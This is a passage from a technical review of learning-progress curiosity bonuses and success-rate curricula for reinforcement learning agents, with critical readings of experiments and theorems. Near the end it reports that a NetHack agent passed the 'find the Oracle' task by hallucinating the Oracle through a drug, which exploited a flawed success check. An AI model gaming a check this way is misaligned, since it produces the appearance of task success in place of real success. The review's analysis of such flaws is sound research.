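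Kim and colleagues tested the bonus in a simulated room where the agent stands in the middle and can only turn to look around. Each quarter of the room contains spheres. Some stay still, some go back and forth, some move at random, and some behave like animals or people, for instance by chasing another sphere or hiding when the agent looks at them. The agent's aim is to learn to predict the spheres' behaviour. In the mixed room, each kind of behaviour occupies one quarter. In the noisy room, three quarters contain random motion. They repeated the tests with eight variants of the lifelike behaviour. The first two columns of results give final accuracy (the inverse of the final loss) relative to an agent that looks around at random, which scores 1.

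| Bonus | Mixed room | Noisy room | Variants where the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress, one update back | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement of three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The averages for γ-Progress have large standard errors (3.57 and 5.29), and the error bars on the learning curves come from the best five of ten runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Disagreement should fade on noise once the models converge, but here three models didn't converge. With δ-Progress, the agent never fixated on noise, but in seven of the eight variants it showed no clear preference for anything, because two models one update apart were too similar to give a useful signal.

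So the old model has to be old enough, but making it older also prolongs the bonus for things the new model has already learned. Suppose the new model has just learned that the door will open, while the old copy still predicts 0.5. In a model with a single adjustable number, the old copy's squared error takes about 693 more updates to fall by half at γ = 0.9995, and the agent earns a bonus for the door all that time. Kim and colleagues call such a signal overly optimistic about future progress, but they accept some optimism so that the agent doesn't give up on hard things too early.

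The test also made prediction easier than it would be for a robot with a camera. The agent received the positions of the spheres it was looking at instead of images, and its model came with information about which spheres interact.

### Learning Progress Monitoring: predicting the previous model's error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues propose, keeps no old model at all. It trains a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been. The steps are:

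1. The agent acts, and the current model's prediction of the next observation gives an error, which LPM records as the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The second network, the error model, receives the same observation and action and predicts the previous model's log error.
3. The agent earns the predicted old error minus the actual new one.
4. The transition joins the main model's training data, and the log error joins a short queue (100 entries in the maze experiments).
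5. Every N steps, both networks train. The error model learns from errors in the queue, which LPM recorded before the main model's latest update.

The bonus is zero until the queue is full. LPM passes the same-sample test because it measures each error before training on that transition. Its baseline is less noisy than a single old error because it is an average over many outcomes.

Because of the logarithm, halving the error gives the agent a reward of 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. In principle, LPM can therefore keep rewarding improvements too small to matter, although in practice training eventually stalls.

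Hou and colleagues first repeated the test with pairs of handwritten digits that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used for AMA. LPM's bonus reached zero on both the predictable and the random pairs after about 150 training steps, while AMA's took about 400. They then used a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, where the agent saw colour images and received no task reward. One version had no noise, and another had a wall of random pixels in the middle room. In a third, when the agent stood idle, a random photograph replaced its view.

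The paper's account of the maze results is inconsistent. According to the text, LPM had the highest coverage in all three versions, but according to the chart's caption, ETD, the bonus based on temporal distance, was best without noise, with 1,276 places. LPM had the highest coverage in the versions with the noisy wall (1,434) and the idle action (1,340). Its reported average over the three versions, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 places without noise. So the caption is probably right, and the two methods were nearly level in that version.

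A second exploration test, in MountainCar, shows a clearer drawback. The state in this small control task is a car's position and speed. Hou and colleagues divided the possible states into 100 cells and added an action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers instead of the car's state.

| Bonus | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
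| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Action-predicting features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME (scaled distance between successive states) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| ETD | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

LPM's exploration fell the least when noise was added. In the noisy version it led the ensemble by only six points, and its five runs varied widely (±14.6), so that lead is uncertain. Without noise, four other methods explored more than LPM, and the ensemble was ahead of it by almost 15 points. These results give a designer little reason to choose LPM for an environment known to be free of noise.

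With a task reward added, LPM scored highest in four of six Atari games. When idle actions showed random photographs, its score fell by 3.9 per cent on *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent on *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 per cent on *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME scored highest on *Space Invaders* without the photographs, but its score fell to zero with them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million. But in a grid maze with deadly lava, LPM did about as well as ICM, so measuring progress doesn't always work better than a good error bonus.

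### How progress relates to information gain

Behind all these methods is a more exact idea of learning. Suppose the agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment. Information gain measures how far an observation moves those probabilities:

information gain = Σ p_after(h) · log₂ [p_after(h) / p_before(h)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones.

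Suppose an agent tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it lands tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and gains 1 bit of information. If it lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4, so the average gain from the first toss is 0.31 bits. The average surprisal of that toss is 0.81 bits. The other 0.50 bits are noise, and a surprise bonus would reward them too. Once the coin has landed tails, further tosses give the agent no more information about which kind of coin it is.

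For a neural network, tracking the probability of every possible setting of its weights usually takes too much computation, so designers use progress in prediction as a substitute for information gain. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in experiments where each outcome depends only on the chosen action and some fixed hidden facts. In these experiments, progress measured on the observation just seen is on average at least as large as the information gain, even for a learner that updates its beliefs perfectly. In the two-sided puzzle above, average progress on the first toss is 0.36 bits, while the information gain is 0.31 bits. The same-sample trap therefore affects ideal learners too, but only mildly, and for them the excess disappears as they become certain.

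Elmoznino and colleagues propose measuring the improvement on later observations instead. They use a sequence model that learns from its input without changing its weights. The bonus is how much better the model predicts the rest of the rollout when its input includes the current observation. This reward errs in the other direction, giving only 0.07 bits in the coin example if one more toss follows, but 0.309 if ten do.

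The two progress rewards were tested on three tasks, including the code-breaking game *Mastermind*. In the ordinary game, a plain surprise bonus did about as well as training on the task itself. A second version added a colour that the game secretly replaced with random ones before scoring each guess. There, the surprise bonus led to worse results than random guessing, while both progress rewards still performed well. The guarantee is weaker outside such experiments. If a television picks a random channel and stays on it for a while, seeing the channel helps to predict the next picture, so the agent earns the later-observation reward without learning anything about how the television works.

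Hou and colleagues make a stronger claim for LPM, calling its bonus "a monotone indicator of the information gain". For their theorem, they assume that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the mean squared error, and a constant c sets how strongly. They define a reward R as the average log error of parameters drawn from the agent's prior beliefs, minus the log error of parameters fitted to the data. They prove that R is at least the information gain divided by c, and that R is zero when the information gain is zero. Under one further condition, the information gain is also zero when R is zero.

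The theorem does not make the relation monotone, because it still allows a larger reward to come with a smaller information gain. With c = 1, for example, one set of data could have R = 1 and an information gain of 0.9, and another R = 2 and a gain of 0.1, and both would satisfy the theorem. The bound is also loose for large samples. For normally distributed errors, c is half the number of observations, so with 100 observations the theorem only requires R to be at least 2 per cent of the information gain.

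The theorem also doesn't match the algorithm, because its R measures the fitted model's error on the data used to fit it, while LPM measures the current model's error on a new transition. A second theorem is meant to show why the old error must be an average, but its proof needs parameters that fit the data better than the fitted ones. Hou and colleagues recommend using the best possible fit, in which case no such parameters exist. The support for LPM therefore comes from its experiments.

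### Curiosity-Critic: subtracting a learned noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the improvement over the agent's entire history, which takes a lot of computation to measure, and derives an equivalent that takes less. For example, the error for one visit to the door is 0.25 at first, and later training lowers it to 0.125, then 0.0625, and finally 0. The improvements of 0.125, 0.0625 and so on add up to the first error minus the last, because the errors in between cancel. The same is true for every transition in the history. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the total improvement is therefore the sum, over all visits, of the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training.

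The agent can't know the final error in advance. The method replaces it with the expected error of a fully trained model, the noise floor, and trains a small network called the critic to estimate it. At each step, the world model makes its prediction and records the error. It then trains on the observation, and the critic learns to predict the error that remains after this training step. The bonus is

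r_bonus = current error − critic's estimate of the noise floor

The test was a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in the left half had a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random picture on every visit. Methods were compared by their model's error on the left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The error was 1.86 for Curiosity-Critic, 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, 2.94 for one-step progress, and 7.11, no better than an untrained model's, for raw prediction error. A version of Curiosity-Critic that was given the true noise floor reached 1.74, so the learned critic came close to the best this kind of bonus could do.

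Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half, but it would not be in a maze. The noise floor is also unusually easy for the critic to learn. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel is exactly the same distance, about 7.07, from every black-and-white picture, so the noise floor hardly varies from one visit to the next. The critic was within 5 per cent of it after 400 steps. The researchers have not yet tried the method with camera images or in Atari games.

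The time that agents spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results either. In late training, an agent with a visit-count bonus spent 59 per cent of its steps there and still finished at 5.59, while the random agent spent 43 per cent there and finished at 2.35. Perhaps training on random pictures damaged what the shared network had learned about the fixed ones.

The critic's training target has the same-sample problem too, because it is the error on an observation the model has just trained on. *Curiosity-Critic* argues that this error approaches the noise floor as the model converges, which is true if the training steps become very small. With a fixed step size, the model is always biased towards the last sample, and averaging over many samples doesn't remove the bias. The coin example shows the long-run reward each formula would give if the prediction moved a tenth of the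 way towards every outcome. The prediction never settles, so its average error on a fresh toss is 0.263, slightly above the floor of 0.25.

| Bonus, using squared error | Positive term | Subtracted term | Average per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.263 | none | 0.263 |
| One-step progress | 0.263 | 0.213 | 0.050 |
| γ-Progress | 0.250 | 0.263 | −0.013 |
| LPM (without the logarithm) | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0 |
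| Curiosity-Critic | 0.263 | 0.213 | 0.050 |

On average, Curiosity-Critic gives the same reward for this coin as one-step progress does. Its advantage in the grid must therefore have another source, probably averaging, which makes the reward steadier and lets the agent apply what it learns about one cell to others. The near-correct noise floor in the grid suggests that the bias was small there. A designer who uses larger training steps should check for this bias, and could avoid it by training the critic on errors measured before each update, once the model has stopped improving.

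### Changing the learner instead of the bonus

The size of the trap depends on the learner's steps, so a designer can also reduce it by changing those steps. Linke and colleagues compared 14 reward signals on problems with no maze to explore. At each step, the agent chooses one of several numbers to observe, and a separate learner for each number updates its estimate. In the simplest problem, one number is constant, two are noisy around a fixed average, and one drifts slowly. A good agent soon stops observing the constant, observes the noisy pair for longer, and then mostly observes the drifting number. Linke and colleagues tried over 50,000 combinations of signals and settings, with 200 runs of each.

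One of the simplest signals was weight change, which is how far a learner's estimate moves after an observation. It failed with a fixed step size because the estimates of the noisy numbers kept moving. The researchers then gave each learner a rule that raises its step size when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the sign keeps changing. This rule shrank the steps on pure noise, which reduced the reward. Weight change then gave the lowest average error in the simplest problem, 0.108, although two other signals were close, at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding squared error gave an average error of 0.292. In a harder problem with eight numbers, weight change was more clearly the best signal, and some of the others did worse than choosing at random.

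The window-based progress signal did poorly with these better learners, and no window setting fixed this, because the signal rewards only drops in error. A learner that keeps up with the drifting number is always learning, but its error stays level, so it earns no reward. In an environment that keeps changing, it may therefore be better to reward the amount of learning than the drop in error.

These problems have only one state, so the agent never has to travel to make an observation. Linke and colleagues expect the approach to extend to neural networks with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The grid experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* gives some reason for caution, because its world model used Adam and rewarding one-step progress still did worse than random movement. That experiment did not test weight change, but it suggests that a standard optimiser doesn't by itself stop an agent from seeking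 out noise.

People also seem to follow learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), whose work inspired Hou and colleagues, found in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* that people track how much they are improving and tend to explore where they learn the most. In a pilot by Kim and colleagues, twelve adults looked more at robots with lifelike movements than at still, regular or random ones, and γ-Progress produced a similar pattern of attention. These findings make learning progress a plausible account of human curiosity, but they give little evidence about whether a particular formula will train a good agent, since people may measure their progress in ways that none of these formulas capture.

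### Variance, delay, relearning and irrelevance

Real progress is often small compared with the noise in a single observation. If the model's error on some transition falls by 0.005 per update, and individual measurements have a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent needs 400 fresh samples to reduce the standard error to 0.0025, half of the true gain. By then the model has changed. Pooling samples across updates reduces the variance, but the bonus then reflects past progress, so the agent keeps returning to things it has already learned.

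Delay can also make the agent abandon something learnable. Suppose a door follows a rule so complicated that the model's error stays at 0.25 for the first hundred tries. A bonus for falling error would be zero during that time, and the agent would leave before the model started to learn the rule. Subtracting the true noise floor, which is zero here, would keep the reward at 0.25 throughout. A learned floor helps less, because a critic trained on errors that stay at 0.25 will estimate that they are all noise.

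Forgetting creates the opposite fault. After the model has learned the door, the agent may spend a long time elsewhere, and training on the new data may push the door's error back up to 0.16. When the agent returns and the model relearns the rule, the error falls to zero and the agent earns a bonus of up to 0.16 again. It wasn't penalized for the rise because it was elsewhere at the time. An agent could move back and forth between two rooms forever, collecting a bonus in each for relearning what the model forgot while the agent was in the other. Compression progress would subtract the loss, since it rescores old data, but methods that need less computation generally score only what the agent is currently observing. A designer can detect the problem by regularly testing the model on a fixed set of old transitions. If the agent keeps earning bonuses while the error on that set doesn't fall,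 it is probably being rewarded for relearning or for noise.

Even a perfect measure of learning has no connection to the task. If the maze had a thousand side doors, each with its own simple rule, one-step progress could give the agent a reward of up to 0.25 for really learning each rule, or up to 250 in all before discounting, while the reward for reaching the exit is 1.

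## Choosing what to practise by changes in success rate

A designer can tie learning progress to the task by measuring changes in success rate instead of prediction error. This works when the agent has many tasks to practise, such as a hundred mazes or every item in a crafting game. A program called a curriculum picks the next task, favouring those whose success rate is changing. Progress affects only how often the agent attempts each task and is not added to the task's reward.

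The choice matters most when the tasks build on one another. Suppose an agent that has mastered one of the hundred mazes can learn the next longest, but not the one after that. If it picks mazes at random, only one rollout in a hundred is on a maze it can learn from. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out that such an agent needs at least a hundred times as much data per training step, and perhaps more because the other ninety-nine rollouts add noise.

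### Middling difficulty is not progress

A common alternative is to practise tasks of middling difficulty, for instance those with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent. This excludes tasks the agent always fails, which give it no reward to learn from, and tasks it always completes, where it has little left to learn. But a middling success rate doesn't always mean the agent can improve. Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example from *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20 per cent of starts are in a jungle, its success rate climbs to 20 per cent and stays there, and a curriculum based on middling difficulty keeps choosing the task even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

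A finer measure of difficulty doesn't help. One popular score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and gives the finished jungle task 0.16. Regret, the best known return minus the average return, is even worse, giving the task 0.8 because a single lucky start shows that a return of 1 is possible. The change in the task's success rate, by contrast, is zero.

### Estimating the change

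Kanitscheider and colleagues estimate the change with two running averages for each task:

1. Measure the agent's recent success rate x on the task.
2. Move a fast average part of the way towards it: p_fast ← p_fast + a·(x − p_fast).
3. Move a slow average part of the way towards the fast one: p_slow ← p_slow + a·(p_fast − p_slow).
4. Take the difference, p_fast − p_slow, as the learning progress.

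With a = 0.1, if the success rate rises steadily by 1 point per round, the slow average ends up 9 points behind the fast one. Once the success rate levels off, the difference returns to zero. For the jungle planks, both averages settle at 20 per cent.

The curriculum can count only rises in success rate, or it can use the absolute value of the change so that falls count too. A fall usually means that the agent is forgetting the task while it practises others, and more practice can stop that.

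Kanitscheider and colleagues cared more about learning many tasks passably than a few perfectly. Before subtracting, they therefore pass both averages through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

which stretches differences between low success rates. A rise from 0 to 5 per cent counts as 0.32, while a rise from 95 to 100 per cent counts as 0.006. This also makes up for some of the delay in the averages, since success rates are lowest when the agent is just starting to learn a task. Finally, a sampling rule gives about 90 per cent of the practice to roughly the top fifth of tasks. The rule levels off at high scores, so one or two tasks can't take everything.

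### Noise and the time window

A measured success rate is noisy. At a true rate of 50 per cent, an estimate from 200 attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a true gain of 2 points is too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 1 point would take 5,000 attempts per estimate for every task.

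Taking the absolute value turns this noise into apparent progress. Two estimates, each from 200 attempts, differ by 4 percentage points on average when the true rate stays at 50 per cent, and by about 3 for the finished jungle task. They don't differ at all for a task that the agent always or never solves. A progress curriculum is therefore still slightly biased towards tasks of medium difficulty, and this bias fades only as the estimates improve. Stretching the low success rates amplifies some of this noise. When the true rate stays at 5 per cent, the noise in the stretched score is more than five times as large as when the rate stays at 50 per cent.

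Comparing estimates that lie further apart in time reduces the noise but makes the result out of date. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the expected squared error when the two estimates are Δt apart:

error² ≈ 2σ²/(n·Δt²) + ¼·c²·Δt²

Here n is the number of attempts used for each estimate, σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and c is the rate at which the speed of learning changes. The first term measures noise, and the second measures how out of date the estimate is.

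Suppose the success rate is near 50 per cent, n is 200, and the speed of learning rises by 0.02 percentage points per round each round. Comparing adjacent rounds gives a noise error of 5 points per round, far more than any likely gain. Comparing rounds sixty apart reduces the noise error to 0.08 points per round, but the estimate is 0.6 too low because it averages over a period when the agent was learning more slowly. The best gap is about 22 rounds, where noise and averaging each contribute an error of about 0.22. Collecting four times as many attempts shortens the best gap only by a factor of 1.4. The two running averages use the whole history instead of two snapshots, but a designer still has to choose their time scale, which was 1,250 training steps in the *Minecraft* study.

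### The *Minecraft* study

Kanitscheider and colleagues asked an agent for one of 107 items at a time, from dirt to diamond tools. The agent had five minutes of game time to obtain the item and received a task reward of 1 if it succeeded. An item counted as learned once the agent succeeded in more than 5 per cent of attempts. The researchers ran each condition only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they say that runs varied little.

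| Training condition | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, no bonus | 17 |
| Uniform sampling, bonus for every item | 43 |
| Uniform sampling, bonus only for items not yet mastered | about 70 |
| Progress curriculum counting rises only, same bonus | 79 |
| Progress curriculum counting rises and falls, same bonus | 82 |

With uniform sampling alone, the agent learned to obtain only items it could find or make on the surface, such as saplings and wooden tools. It was rewarded only for obtaining the requested item, so an agent asked for dirt would get no reward for making its first stone pickaxe.

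The exploration bonus rewarded the agent for collecting any of the items, regardless of which one the study had requested. The bonus for an item halved with each further copy in the same episode. A copy counted only if it raised the agent's stock of that item to a new high, so the agent couldn't earn bonuses by dropping and picking up the same log. With the bonus, the total rose from 17 items to 43, including stone tools and a few iron ones.

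But the bonus also distracted the agent. The first copy of an item was worth 0.5, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.05, so an agent could earn as much by quickly gathering forty easy items as by completing its assigned task. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore removed an item from the bonus once the agent's success rate on it passed 10 per cent, and put it back if the rate fell below that again. This let them raise the coefficient to 0.5, and the total reached about 70. Because the two changes were made together, we can't separate their effects.

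The progress curriculum added the last 12 items, including half of the golden items and a few diamond ones. It gave the agent more practice at connecting a request with a skill it was starting to learn. It probably also helped indirectly, because an agent that keeps making iron ingots can more often make something from iron.

Most of the improvement from 17 to 82 came from the bonus and its removal rule. The study didn't test the curriculum without a bonus or compare it with one based on medium difficulty. The 5 per cent threshold is also low. Agents had a 50 per cent chance of keeping their inventory when a new episode began, so not every success started with an empty inventory.

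Counting falls in success rate as well as rises made training far more stable, though it raised the final total by only three items, too few to mean much with one run each. When the curriculum counted only rises, the agent could get better at collecting saplings, and the curriculum would then set that task more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface, got better at collecting other surface items and forgot how to work underground. Only 24 of the 107 items were surface items, so the total dropped sharply. It recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and then the cycle began again. When falls counted too, occasional practice of old items was enough to prevent this.

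### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) already included the idea of practising a task on which success is falling. A "teacher" program chooses tasks for a "student" model using only the student's scores. The paper tests four ways of turning scores into choices. The simplest compares the student's latest score on a task with its previous score on that task. Two others fit a straight line through several scores and use its slope. The fourth keeps a short list of recent score changes for each task, draws one at random from each list, and picks the task with the largest draw.

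None of the four teacher algorithms was best on every task, but using the absolute value of the change in success rate improved almost all of them. When a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, the teacher beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made schedule. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made schedule was hard to beat. In a *Minecraft* maze with up to four rooms, an agent trained only on the hardest version made no progress. It learned slowly when trained on five versions sampled uniformly, and the teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule.

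These mixed results fit the argument about the hundred mazes. With five tasks, uniform sampling spends at least a fifth of its time on learnable tasks whenever there are any, so a curriculum has less wasted practice to remove than it does with 107 tasks.

### Endless variants of the same task

Some tasks can be learned but are not worth learning, as with the side doors in the maze. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations.

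Their solution is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given a list of what the agent already does well. The curriculum then multiplies the usual progress weight of each boring task by 0.001. With 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks that all show equal progress, this cuts the boring tasks' share of practice from 86 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Crafter* with 15 tasks that they considered interesting and 90 numerical variants, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They added 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. They ran each method ten times and counted a task as learned if its success rate reached 20 per cent.

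| How the curriculum chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

With the filtered curriculum, the agent seems to have learned more of the boring tasks too, about 68 against 46, although it hardly practised them. An agent that can make an iron pickaxe has probably already learned most of what it needs to collect seven pieces of wood. In *BabyAI*, a grid world with 1,364 sequences of instructions, agents trained with the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

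Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model with an oracle that had the correct labels for which tasks counted as interesting, and the results were almost the same. This was an easy test, because the boring tasks were designed to be boring. The filter also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones, but these are easy to recognise too. The tests don't show how it would do with a task that looks dull but is a necessary step towards something else.

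They also reduced a bias in the progress estimate by normalising success rates by those of a random policy. A task that random actions often solve starts with a high success rate, so the function that stretches low rates would otherwise hide the agent's early progress on it.

When the set of possible tasks is unlimited, a language model can propose them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks for a simulated kitchen and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check, in which a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether the new task is interesting.

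### Too many goals to count

Tracking a separate average success rate for each task stops working when there are thousands of tasks, because each task gets too few attempts. An agent with 500,000 episodes for 25,000 tasks can attempt each one about 20 times. At a 50 per cent success rate, the difference between the average of the first ten attempts and that of the last ten has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Testing every task 200 times would take 5 million episodes for a single round of estimates, ten times as many as the whole training run.

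Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a network to predict success from the text of a goal. It learns from the outcomes of recent episodes, and the method stores earlier versions of its weights. Learning progress is then the absolute difference between the current prediction and an old one:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

This resembles γ-Progress, which compares an old and a new model of the environment, but here the models predict the agent's own success. Because the network gives similar predictions for similar goals, attempting one goal also updates the estimates for others the agent has never tried.

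The MAGELLAN experiments used *Little-Zoo*, a text game where the agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, grows plants and uses them to feed animals. Of the game's 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, for instance because the scene had no water, and only 0.1 per cent involved growing carnivores. Over eight runs per method, only MAGELLAN reached a 90 per cent success rate in every category without help from an expert. Uniform sampling and keeping a separate average for each goal did not.

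A method that tracked progress within groups of goals defined by an expert learned faster than MAGELLAN. The expert had put all the impossible goals into one group, so the agent could avoid them by skipping that group, whereas MAGELLAN kept trying them through random exploration. A designer who can sort the goals reliably may not need MAGELLAN.

For goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate averages, which can only default to zero for a new goal. Its error was much larger for carnivore goals, at 0.30, and it misclassified some of them as impossible. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalising from small models in a controlled game.

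### What past progress leaves out

Even a perfect record of past progress isn't enough to identify the best task to practise next. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, show that choosing the task with the largest expected gain is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and it doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold when tasks build on one another. Past progress also doesn't help in choosing among tasks the agent has never solved, because the estimated progress is zero both for tasks within reach and for impossible ones.

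Before training starts, their method uses a language model to estimate which tasks are likely to help with others, and which existing skills suggest that the agent is ready for a new task. The curriculum then gives more weight to progress on tasks that should help with many unsolved ones. It also reserves a tenth of the practice for tasks that the agent can't yet do but seems ready to learn.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in *Craftax*, a more complex relative of *Crafter*. With all goals weighted equally, a plain progress curriculum beat both uniform sampling and a curriculum based on medium difficulty. The 2021 study had not made this direct comparison. Adding the language model's estimates sped up learning slightly but made little difference to the final result. The estimates helped more when the agent could use skills learned for other goals, raising the final average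 success rate from 25.5 to 31.3 per cent.

The gains were much larger when only one goal counted. The success rate for placing a furnace was 79 per cent with the estimates and zero without them, and for reaching the dungeon it was 44 per cent with them and 2 per cent without. But the plain curriculum was at a disadvantage because it gave no weight to progress on other goals, so the agent mostly practised those at random until it made progress on the target. Results also varied substantially across the five runs.

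A success rate also depends on when it is measured. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains an agent that attempts the same goal over several episodes and remembers the earlier ones. If the goal requires finding a hidden object, the agent may fail nearly every first attempt but succeed in 90 per cent of later ones. The goal then looks impossible from the immediate success rate, even though the success rate after adaptation shows that the agent has almost mastered it.

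Pappalardo's method, ULEE, trains an agent on goals that it still fails between 10 and 90 per cent of the time after adaptation. In grid worlds, its agent reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals in twenty episodes as one trained with DIAYN. Measuring success after adaptation helped more on harder tasks. However, ULEE still selects goals of middling difficulty, so it could get stuck on something like the jungle planks. Selecting goals by changes in the success rate after adaptation, rather than by its level, could avoid this.

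### Where newer methods keep or replace the estimate

Recent curricula still use changes in performance when they can sort tasks into a manageable number of groups. *TransCurriculum* (2026), which trains legged robots, subtracts a running average of the reward from the current average within each group of walking conditions. For language models, *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups questions by the number of reasoning steps and chooses among the groups with the teacher-student approach. The reward for this choice is the gain in accuracy over a baseline. *SPARD* (2026) uses learning progress to adjust the weights of the training data and of the different rewards. Grouping makes the estimates less noisy but can hide changes. If half the tasks in a group improve by 10 points and the other half get worse by 10, the group shows no progress.

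Other curricula for language models choose questions by difficulty instead, which can be measured from a few sampled answers without keeping a history. In the experiments in *Manifold Bandits* (2026), models learned faster when questions were chosen by difficulty alone than when they were sampled uniformly, and training took about as long. Some methods that choose among groups of questions have also come to rely on difficulty. *DUMP* (2025) scores each group by the average absolute advantage, where the advantage is how far an answer's reward lies above or below what is typical for the question. If answers are marked only right or wrong and the advantage isn't scaled further, this average is 2p(1 − p) for a question the model answers correctly with probability p. The score is therefore highest for questions of middling difficulty, although it is meant to find where the model can learn most.

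*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses p(1 − p) to choose mathematics problems, which the model itself keeps rewriting during training. Past progress would be hard to use because a newly written problem has no earlier attempts to compare with. The jungle problem is less severe because a mathematics problem is the same on every attempt, but it can still arise. If a model guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, its success rate is 25 per cent, so the question scores 0.19, three quarters of the maximum.

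To keep out trivial variants, Röpke and colleagues reject a rewritten problem if its wording is too close to the original. This check compares only the words, so it is cruder than asking a language model what is interesting. In one of their examples, a problem about fog crossing a city becomes one about artificial fog crossing a test field, with the same numbers and answer. If the model has already mastered the original, the new version will usually get a low score and be left out. If the model solves the original half the time, both versions can score highly, and it may practise the same calculation twice.

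## Measuring how far along a task the agent is

A curriculum can pick a task that the agent is ready to learn, but the agent may still get no reward until the end of each attempt. An estimate of task progress can be used to reward it earlier. The estimate gives every situation a number, usually 0 at the start and 1 at completion, so a half-finished attempt can earn more than one that made no progress. The designer has to decide how to estimate progress and how to turn the estimate into a reward.

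### Where the number comes from

Designers often write the progress estimate by hand. In a maze, it might be the distance left to the exit, and in a crafting game, the share of required items the agent is carrying. Anyone can inspect these estimates, and a simulator can compute them at every step. But it is easy to choose a bad one. For instance, the straight-line distance to the exit is small when only a wall separates the agent from it, even if the route around the wall is long.

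A language model can write the feature instead. Given a description of the task and the simulator's variables, it writes a short function that computes progress from those variables. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) did this for 20 tasks with two robot hands, using a method called ProgressCounts. The approach needs variables such as exact object positions, but a robot in a real kitchen has camera images instead.

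For images, researchers train a model on videos or demonstrations. The usual label is elapsed time. If a successful demonstration starts at t₀ and finishes at t_S, the label for the frame at time t is

progress = (t − t₀)/(t_S − t₀)

so a frame 12 seconds into a 20-second demonstration gets 0.6. Nobody has to label frames by hand or record the demonstrator's actions. Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress from Experts*, used only observations of expert play to learn a steadily increasing measure of progress in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The measure helped agents explore in tasks with rare rewards.

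A reward model can also learn from comparisons. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of NetHack's on-screen messages, then trained the reward model to match its preferences. They set low rewards to zero to filter out noise, and divided the rest by a number that grew with how often the message had already appeared in the rollout. Agents trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself.

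With the task reward added, Motif's agent also succeeded about 30 per cent of the time at the task of finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent took a drug and hallucinated an Oracle next to itself, which passed because the task's check looked only for the Oracle's picture beside the agent. A good progress signal doesn't fix a flaw like this in the task reward, and by making exploration more effective it can make the agent more likely to find the flaw.

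### Turning the number into a reward

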